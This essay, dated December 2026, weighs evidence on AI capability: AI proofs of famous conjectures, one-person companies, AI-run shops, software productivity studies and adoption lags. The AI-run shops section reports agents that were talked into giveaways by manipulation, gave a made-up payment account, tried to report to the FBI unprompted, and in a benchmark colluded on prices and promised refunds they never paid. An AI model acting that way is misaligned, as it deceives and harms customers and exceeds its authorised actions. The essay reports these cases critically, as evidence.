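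Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called OpenAI's proof the most important by an AI to date, by a significant margin. The proof lost money. OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which is more than the prize, and OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize anyway. The proof also didn't change what engineers do. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, had written that an answer in either direction would be intellectually interesting but wouldn't radically transform how people model the weather or the climate, because they already know from experience how well their methods work.

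**3SUM and shortest paths.** A month later, a result appeared that fits Patel's question almost exactly. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps. The corresponding method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent and built a large part of a field on those two assumptions.

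Their reasons included an argument from absence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a previously unposted draft from about two years earlier. The draft's first reason for believing the 3SUM assumption is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." That inference was reasonable by the rule in the previous section, since a fast method would have been more likely to turn up if one existed, but its conclusion was wrong.

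Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered a method that lowers both exponents. They then simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network, which amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when you need only some of the entries in the answer. Suppose the tables measure N by D and D by N, and you want N²/√D of the N² entries. Working them out one at a time takes about N²√D steps. The best general method computes the whole answer in slightly more than N² steps. Claude's method starts from an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. This takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than writing down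 the full answer would take.

All the main ingredients were in the published literature, and the oldest had been there for more than 40 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had even tried similar approaches themselves, using a different algebraic identity, without success. A system that had read everything made a connection between known things that experts had missed, which is what Patel had asked for in 2023. (The medical cure in Patel's example is another matter, and none of these proofs bears on it.)

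The practical gain is close to nothing. The new exponents are 1.9992 instead of 2 and 2.9995 instead of 3. For a list of a billion numbers, the improvement in 3SUM is a factor of

n^0.0008 = (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

or less than 2%, and that ignores the extra overhead that complicated algorithms usually carry. To make 3SUM twice as fast, the list would need 2^1250 numbers, which is vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Later improvements may do better. For now, though, a discovery can overturn a field's central assumptions without saving anybody a noticeable amount of computing time.

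**The Riemann hypothesis.** In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Alpöge, using an internal Anthropic model, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends the statement to a larger family of functions. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics checked the proof within a day and announced that they had "full confidence" in it.

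Nobody understands it well yet. The AI's ordinary-language version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it a "massive, unreadable travesty". On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the new proofs by how well people have digested them. The pair's related proof about the Euler equations came first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts recognise but still needs a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last.

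Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. According to Williams, Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. But mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers on its consequences, so confirming it changes little for anyone who was already relying on it. Any value beyond the answer itself lies in the methods, which people have only begun to extract.

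None of these proofs is a dominant success on its own, but together they come closer to one than anything else on record. In the 26 years since the Clay Institute published its list of seven problems, people working without AI have solved one, while people working with AI solved two in under three months. People who use AI are now far enough ahead at settling famous conjectures that newspapers have reported it. However, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's. Other mathematicians are still working through it, and if it holds up, the lead is smaller than it looks. Even so, someone who says in December 2026 that AI has no overwhelming achievement has to mean no *commercial or political* one. Premise 5 as Patel originally stated it was true at the time but is now false.

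People disagree about how much this shows about AI's capability in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Naming it in advance gives the test some weight, because nobody can accuse Yudkowsky's side of picking it after seeing the result. But Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

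There are two explanations for why the successes have come in mathematics and not in business. One is that AI is broadly capable, and successes come first in mathematics because capability leads to success there almost automatically. OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes eight days after its training began, whereas a company would need longer than that to sign a contract to use it. The other explanation is that AI is very good at problems with checkable answers and considerably worse at everything else. Both predict the record so far, so it can't show which is right, but evidence from business might.

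### One-person companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview published in early 2024 that a group of technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Altman gave no odds, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked at the company's developer event in May 2025 when this would happen and answered 2026, with 70 to 80% confidence.

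As of December 2026, no company has clearly met that description. In June, *Solo-Unicorn* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, still described such companies as something for the future. It quoted Engin Caglar, a consultant who has co-written a study with fifty ideas for such companies and expects the first ones in four to nine years.

The closest candidate for a one-person billion-dollar company is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had built it with AI tools and a single employee, his brother, and that it was on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year. Medvi therefore had two people, and the $1.8 billion was projected sales, not a valuation. The headcount also leaves out most of the people who do the work, since outside companies supply the doctors, pharmacies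 and shipping. Critics also attacked the company's advertising. Even if Medvi qualified under a generous definition, it would be weak evidence of great AI capability, because demand for weight-loss drugs was so strong that somebody with good marketing was likely to get rich selling them regardless of what AI could do.

Smaller one-person businesses are doing well. The number of people running a business alone and earning over $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to figures from the payments company Stripe reported in International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). The numbers earning over $5 million and over $10 million grew faster, nearly tripling. The figures don't include the underlying counts, so there could be dozens of such businesses or thousands, and Stripe doesn't credit AI with all of the growth. A company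 valued at ten times its annual sales would need to sell $100 million a year, ten times Stripe's highest threshold, to be worth a billion dollars.

One of these businesses is ChatPRD, which makes an AI tool for people who plan software products. It has more than 100,000 users, and its founder, Claire Vo, says she is its only full-time human employee. Nine AI agents do other jobs, such as answering sales enquiries and managing Vo's calendar. A few years ago, a company with that many users would probably have had a support team. Vo's description doesn't rule out contractors or part-time staff, though, and whether such workers count will also matter when judging any claim to be the first one-person billion-dollar company.

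If the year ends without a one-person billion-dollar company, that should substantially lower confidence in Amodei's view. Take his forecast as 75%, and suppose that a sceptic would have said 5%. The absence then has a probability of 0.25 on Amodei's view and 0.95 on the sceptic's, a likelihood ratio of 0.26, so someone who began by giving the two views equal weight should end at about 21% for Amodei's. But his view combined a claim about what AI can do with a claim about how founders would behave, and the second seems weaker. A founder whose company is heading for a billion dollars can easily afford to hire and has good reason to, if only so that the business survives when the founder is ill. Investors would probably insist on it. A company with twenty employees that would once have needed two thousand would be nearly as strong evidence of AI's capability, but it would not fulfil the forecast.

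A one-person billion-dollar company might not be a dominant success, because a billion dollars is a small sum in most industries. The company would be famous and would be striking evidence that AI can replace a staff, but it might have little effect on its larger competitors.

### Shops run by an AI

Some experiments put an AI in charge of a business instead of a human founder. These test capability more directly, because the experimenters have already chosen to use the AI and it keeps whatever it earns. If it does badly, that is probably because it can't do the work.

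In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the model could search the web for suppliers, set prices, talk to customers over the office chat system and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. By Anthropic's account, the model did the job badly. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it didn't take the offer. It told people to send payments to an account it had made up, sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and repeatedly let customers talk it into discounts. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it wouldn't have hired the model for the job.

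Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and better tools. The shop now had a customer-record system, a second agent acting as chief executive, and a rule that the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Much of the improvement seems to have come from these procedures, which human shops use to avoid the same mistakes. The AI shopkeeper was still easy to manipulate. When the Wall Street Journal hosted a version in its newsroom that winter, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

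Andon Labs also built a simulation to compare models under the same conditions. Backlund and Petersson described it in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over many simulated months. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But some of its runs went badly. In one, the model wrongly decided that its business had failed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. None of the individual decisions in the simulation is difficult, but the models had to make thousands of them in a row and failed when they lost track.

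In a harder version from November 2025, the score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, about $8,000, or 16 times the starting money. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Part of the model's success came from methods that would get a real shopkeeper into trouble, including agreeing on prices with competitors and promising refunds it didn't pay.

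These results support the explanation that AI is much better at problems with checkable answers than at running something for months. A 2025 model that could write working programs in minutes couldn't reliably sell soft drinks at a profit. But all of these models are older than the ones that produced the proofs, and results improved steeply from spring 2025 to early 2026, so the early losses are weak evidence about the systems of December 2026. In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in San Francisco, with a three-year lease and an agent called Luna in charge of stock, prices and hiring human staff. One shop can't earn enough to be a dominant success, but if agents like Luna outperformed human managers in many shops, it would be hard to argue that AI is good only at mathematics and code.

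The signs people have named differ a lot in how much they would prove. Several that have appeared fall short of dominance, and at least one that hasn't appeared would also fall short.

| Expected sign | Who expected it or asked for it | Has it appeared by December 2026? | Is it dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discovery made by a language model | Patel, 2023 | Yes, repeatedly since May 2026 | No single discovery is; together they come close, for famous conjectures |
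| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yudkowsky, as a warning sign | Yes, on November 20, 2026 | No, it is a famous result |
| A flood of new software | Judge, 2025 | Partly, in app stores | No, because every developer can add to it |
| A one-person company worth a billion dollars | Altman, 2024; Amodei, 2025 | No clear case | Probably not, even if it appeared |
| An AI that runs a business at a profit | Anthropic and Andon Labs, as an experiment | Yes, on a very small scale | No |
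| AI revenue comparable to the world's wages | Patel, 2026 | No | Yes, if one company earned most of it |
| One firm using AI to take over an industry | Sceptics, as a test | No | Yes |
| An AI that seizes power | Sceptics, as a test | No | Yes |

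## From good task performance to software people use

Premise 1 of the sceptic's argument is that a system this capable would produce finished, valuable work. Software is a natural place to test this premise because AI is better at programming than at almost any other paid work, programmers adopted the tools early, and app stores publicly list every new product.

Judge (2025) made the best-known version of the argument about software in *Where's the Shovelware?*, a post from September 3. (Shovelware is software made quickly with little concern for quality.) Judge had been an early fan of AI coding tools and had just told someone that AI made him about 25% faster. Then a METR trial found that programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and he began to wonder whether he was fooling himself too.

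So he tested himself. Before each task he estimated how long it would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished. After six weeks the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21%, but he accepted that this could be chance and thought he would need another four months of data even to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. With data this noisy, it's probably a coincidence that his 21% is close to METR's 19%. But Judge could rule out that AI was making him twice as fast, because an effect that large would have shown up.

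Judge then looked at charts of new software releases. He argued that if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should be a flood of new apps, websites and games, including "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main online shop for PC games. The charts were "flat at best", with no visible change when AI coding became common. He concluded that nobody was releasing more software than before, and advised programmers who felt pressured to adopt the tools to trust their gut.

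In December 2025 the software trainer Jason Gorman asked the same question and called it the Gorman Paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we haven't met any aliens if they are common. Patel was still asking Amodei about the missing "renaissance of software" in early 2026.

This argument is stronger than the one about giant companies because it needs only two of the four links. The tools have to help people finish software, and enough people have to use them. A flood of software can exist even if the apps aren't good and no one captures a market, and an app store lists a new app whether or not anybody notices it.

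In *I've got your shovelware right here*, the programmer Justin Searls replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, "the precise window when AI coding tools finally became worth a damn". Even after that, few people were using the new coding agents. One manager told Searls about a team that had an unlimited budget for Anthropic's tools, but none of its developers had used them in August.

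Searls also argued that a flood wasn't needed, since a single project that AI had sped up would prove that the tools work. He offered one of his own, which had taken about three hours of his attention over two days. It would have taken weeks by hand, so he wouldn't have bothered. His example is a good answer to someone who thinks AI can't help anybody. But Judge was asking about the many developers who said they had become extraordinarily productive, and one example doesn't show that many of them had.

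### Timing programmers with and without AI

The trial that unsettled Judge took place between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. But METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was only just distinguishable from zero.

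METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. In a later note on how it had presented the trial, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true in general. The lesson about estimates has held up well, and it is a reason to discount enthusiastic reports from programmers, including those Judge was arguing against.

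METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR also warned readers not to rely on these numbers. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, for fear of being assigned to do them without it. The trial couldn't measure how much AI helped with tasks that developers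 didn't submit, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimates.

METR has since tried two other methods. One was a survey (METR, 2026), in which respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. This is weak evidence, because people had badly misjudged their own speed before. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, gave lower answers than any other group.

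The other method gives everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is large for two models released in the same year. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and nobody worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with using no AI.

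### The flood arrives

The flood of new apps that Judge had looked for came within a year. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, first reported in the New York Times. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store grew by 30% in 2025, to about 600,000. In the first half of 2026 it was about 560,000, double the number in the same period of 2025. The yearly low was 420,000, in 2022, and the record was 890,000, in 2016, long before AI could write an app. At the current pace, 2026 will end with more than a million new apps.

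Sensor Tower relies on its own incomplete data rather than Apple's records, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much the same using their own panel of apps. The number of new iPhone apps was between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's Play Store fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

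The number of new games on Steam also rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, according to *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on a game developers' forum. Almost all of the increase was in games that Steam's owner labels "limited games" because they haven't yet shown much sign of an audience. The post credits AI, but part of the rise came in 2024, before coding agents were any good, so there may be other causes.

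Few people seem to want the new apps. App Store downloads rose by only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026. According to TechSpot, most of the people behind the surge in new apps have little or no coding experience and describe what they want to an AI tool in ordinary language. Many of their apps copy existing ones, and some don't work as advertised.

The flood of new software did arrive, but much of it came from people who couldn't have shipped anything before, whereas Judge had asked why productive developers weren't shipping more. That's a substantial effect of AI, and arguably a more surprising one than faster developers would be, but it doesn't show how much faster a professional can now deliver a product.

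### How a 180% gain shrinks to 30%

Demirer and colleagues come closer to answering that. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combined public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. The study followed the work through six stages. Programmers write lines of code in files, save their changes in bundles called *commits*, and group commits into *pull requests*, which colleagues review and merge into a project. From time to time, somebody packages the project as a *release*, a numbered version for people to use.

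Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who never adopted it, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and was at work on the matching date one year earlier. They then compared how their output changed. They took the comparison developers from the year before because by 2025 many developers who showed no public sign of using AI were probably using it privately.

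New users of almost any tool are unusually active while they try it out, so the main results come from 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of the measured effect of AI may therefore come from busy people picking up new tools, but the effects on commits are much larger than 23%.

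| Stage | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable | +30% |

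The main result is that commits rise by about 180%, but projects rise by only about 50% and releases by about 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the drop, because autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so they add to the 180% but not to the 30%. Without them, commits rise by 145%. The totals also add up effects from different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. But the increase also shrinks from commits to releases among users of interactive agents alone.

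The release figures are the least reliable part of the evidence. Demirer and colleagues measured growth relative to each developer's earlier output, so they had to exclude everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. That removed most of the sample, including anyone who finished a first product thanks to AI. The results also varied by tool. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code released 29% more, while the effects for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent were close to zero.

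In three of the app stores, Demirer and colleagues also counted how many downloads or ratings each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals stayed flat or fell, even though there were more new apps. On the App Store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't reaching people in meaningful numbers.

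That may be a little too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings than before. Most of the new apps are going unused, but the number with at least a small audience may well have grown.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. They couldn't see the software that companies write for internal use or sell to other companies, which is a large part of the industry. They had barely a year of data on agents, and new apps take time to find users. All the developers in the study had adopted their tools by the end of 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out that November, so the 30% figure is probably out of date.

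### Why more code doesn't mean much more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model of *weak links*. A weak link is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. If AI writes code ten times as fast but the same people have to review it, most of the extra code has to wait.

In the model, each stage combines what comes from the stage before, such as code, with effort at that stage, such as review. Suppose that AI multiplies the amount of code by A while the human effort stays the same. The output of the stage is then multiplied by

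G = [w × A^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

The weight w measures how much the stage depends on the code. For small changes, 1% more code raises output by w%. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. When s is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

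Demirer and colleagues estimate s at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. As an illustration, take equal weights, w = 0.5, and let AI produce ten times as much code:

G = (0.5/1000 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Ten times the code raises the final product by only about 26%, compared with 21% for twice the code. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because the first term inside the brackets falls to zero and the human half remains.

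The weight that best fits their data is 0.75, not 0.5, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%. But there are five stages between lines of code and a release, and each absorbs part of the gain. If we apply the formula five times with the fitted values, an infinite supply of code would increase releases by about 9%. That is close to the 10% they measured for autocomplete, a tool that helps only with writing code. Interactive agents increased releases by 20%, about twice the 9% ceiling, so the agents must have helped with later stages too.

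The estimate of 0.25 is rough, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They chose both numbers to fit the results for one tool from 2022, assumed that they were the same at every stage, and held human effort fixed, although people who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. But the general pattern doesn't depend on this estimate. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and also found that AI raised coding productivity without an equal rise in software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

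Sceptical programmers had reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. The essay *Let's talk about LLMs* cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who suggested that five-sixths of the time spent on a software task goes to work other than coding, such as planning and testing. If AI cut the coding time to zero, the task would still take five-sixths as long, so a programmer could finish 20% more tasks in the same time. Its author spends most of the working day finding out what people want, writing specifications, and getting feedback on prototypes, and sees little gain from faster coding.

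The ceiling exists because the human effort stays the same. If AI multiplies both inputs by ten, the formula gives ten times the output, whatever the weights. Even a partial takeover of the human work makes a big difference. In the example with equal weights, ten times the code gives 1.26 times the output if effective review stays the same, but about 2.5 times if effective review doubles. Brooks's arithmetic has the same limitation, since it applies only if AI speeds up coding alone.

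### When AI takes over the human steps

One company has already handed much of its code review to AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at this mid-sized software firm in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the firm's technical chief announced that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

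AI's share of that increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so it could come from better models and AI reviewers or from something unrelated. The true multiplier should be between roughly 1.5 and 2.09. The gain was about 12% in the company's older code and 44% in projects begun since 2022.

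A public target gives people a reason to game it, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, which is the bottleneck the weak-link model predicts. The company got around it by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

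Bad code may have got through. The share of changes that were later undone stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. They also warn that pull requests don't measure value, and that results from this company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools, show what is possible rather than what is typical.

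Skimping on the human steps has gone worse elsewhere. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how the internet company Cloudflare used AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, and had other agents review the code. The first public version couldn't run the default Next.js application and had serious security holes. One cause was that the agents had copied the original's tests feature by feature and left out many of the odd ones its developers had added over the years after something went wrong. The essay also cites figures from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. In 2026, 70.8% of changes to the main version of a product passed their checks, the lowest rate in over five years.

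This is the gap between a good score on a benchmark and finished work: a product needs somebody to notice which tests are missing.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to a product. It gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

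An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is very fast, and it's hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only gets better at small, well-defined tasks. The index covers more than software, and the agent has to turn a client's brief into a finished piece of work. But the client has already decided what is worth making and is willing to pay for it, so the index doesn't test whether AI can choose what to make or find buyers.

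A rising success rate may have little visible effect at first. Suppose that a freelancer lets AI try every project, spends a tenth of the usual project time checking the result, and redoes the failures by hand. At a 2.5% success rate, the average project takes 0.1 + 0.975 = 1.075 times as long as before, so using the AI wastes time. At 41.3%, it takes 0.687 times as long, and the freelancer can finish about 46% more projects. At 90%, the freelancer can finish five times as many. These numbers assume that checking is quick and catches every failure, which is optimistic. Still, a tool's success rate can rise a lot while the tool goes from useless to slightly useful, and most of the productivity gain comes at the highest success rates.

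### Was the missing flood good evidence in 2025?

Judge's charts were good evidence against the claim Judge was attacking, that large numbers of developers had already become extraordinarily productive. If half of all developers had doubled what they shipped, new releases would have risen by 50%, and the charts would have shown it. The likelihood ratio for that claim was therefore far below 1. METR's trial was also evidence against it, and nothing published since suggests that the tools of early 2025 were doubling most programmers' output of finished software.

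The flat line in software releases was poor evidence about whether the tools worked at all. Suppose a fifth of developers used agents in spring 2025, and each released 20% more software, the effect that Demirer and colleagues later measured. Total releases would have risen by 4%, which nobody would have noticed on a noisy chart. A flat line was almost equally likely whether AI was helping those developers that much or not at all.

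Judge's broader conclusion, that nobody was shipping more than before, was already going out of date when he published it. New apps had been increasing since about the middle of 2025, just after much of his data ended. By the time Gorman asked the question in December, the App Store was finishing a year of 30% growth. Searls was right about the timing, although he couldn't have proved it then. Sceptics had heard many times that the latest tools were the ones that really worked, a reply that *Let's talk about LLMs* calls self-discrediting. This time, people could check the claim by waiting a few months, and it was true, at least for the number of apps.

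Anyone who counted the lack of a flood of new apps against AI in 2025 should now count its arrival in AI's favour, because this is the shovelware Judge asked for. Some critics now ask about downloads instead, which is reasonable but a different test. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so total downloads might have stayed flat even if the new apps had been excellent. The growing share of apps that almost nobody rates is better evidence of low quality, though new developers who don't know how to get their apps noticed would produce the same pattern. MacStories, which reviews apps, has noticed that many new developers get in touch only after their app is on sale, whereas most developers used to write before the launch.

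## How long adoption takes, and whether delay is an excuse

The people behind the flood of new apps could sign up for an AI coding tool and start the same evening, without anyone's permission. But most paid work happens inside organisations, where a new tool needs a budget and a security review, and staff have to change their habits. Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument, that someone would put a capable system to use at scale, therefore needs a time limit. Defenders usually reply that the time isn't up, because the *adoption lag* (the time between a capability becoming available and its wide use in ordinary work) has been long for earlier technologies too.

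### Factories and computers

Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them in a light single-storey shed, and stop one section without halting the rest. But this usually required a new factory and engineers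 who had learned how to design one, and an owner whose steam plant still ran had little reason to scrap it. Growing industries that were already building new plants switched first. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

David wrote about dynamos because economists were puzzled by computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had written that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) applies his remark to AI. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, almost 25 years after the microprocessor was introduced, and stayed high for about a decade.

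Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named and explained this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain people and redesign how they work. This is an investment, but unlike a new machine, it mostly doesn't appear in the accounts. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units of output, and the firm takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign it. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the firm is building something valuable. If the redesign later lets the same 100 people produce 110 units, measured productivity jumps and overstates the progress, because it omits the earlier investment from the inputs. On a chart, the dip and later rise look like a J.

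The J-curve is a respectable theory but also a very convenient one, because a firm at the bottom of the J looks the same in the statistics as a firm that has bought something useless. Telling them apart requires looking inside the firm to see whether people are redesigning their work.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a forecast on this history. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption, which depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and think the full economic effects of AI will take decades.

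According to David, the slowest part of adopting electricity was redesigning the factory. Electricity also required new wires and motors, whereas office workers can use a new AI model on computers they already have. That is a reason to expect AI to spread faster, but having the computers doesn't shorten that kind of redesign.

### How much businesses use AI now

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports US Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of American business establishments now use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use it. Firms seem to underestimate how much they will use AI, since the current overall figure is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months ago.

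The trend is harder to read than the level because the survey question changed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, traces the same survey back to September 2023, when 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 it was about 10%. The Bureau then started asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure immediately jumped to about 18%.

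Since that change, the share has risen from about 18% to 25% in roughly a year. When a technology follows the usual S-shaped path, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate, which gives one way to compare AI with electricity. The ratio for businesses using AI rose from 18/82 to 25/75, or by about 50% in a year. The ratio for electric power in factories took about two decades to rise from 5/95 to 50/50, which is about 15% a year. If AI kept up its pace, half of American businesses would be using it by the middle of 2029. The comparison favors AI, because a business counts as a user even if one employee occasionally uses a chatbot, while David's figures measured how much of the power was electric.

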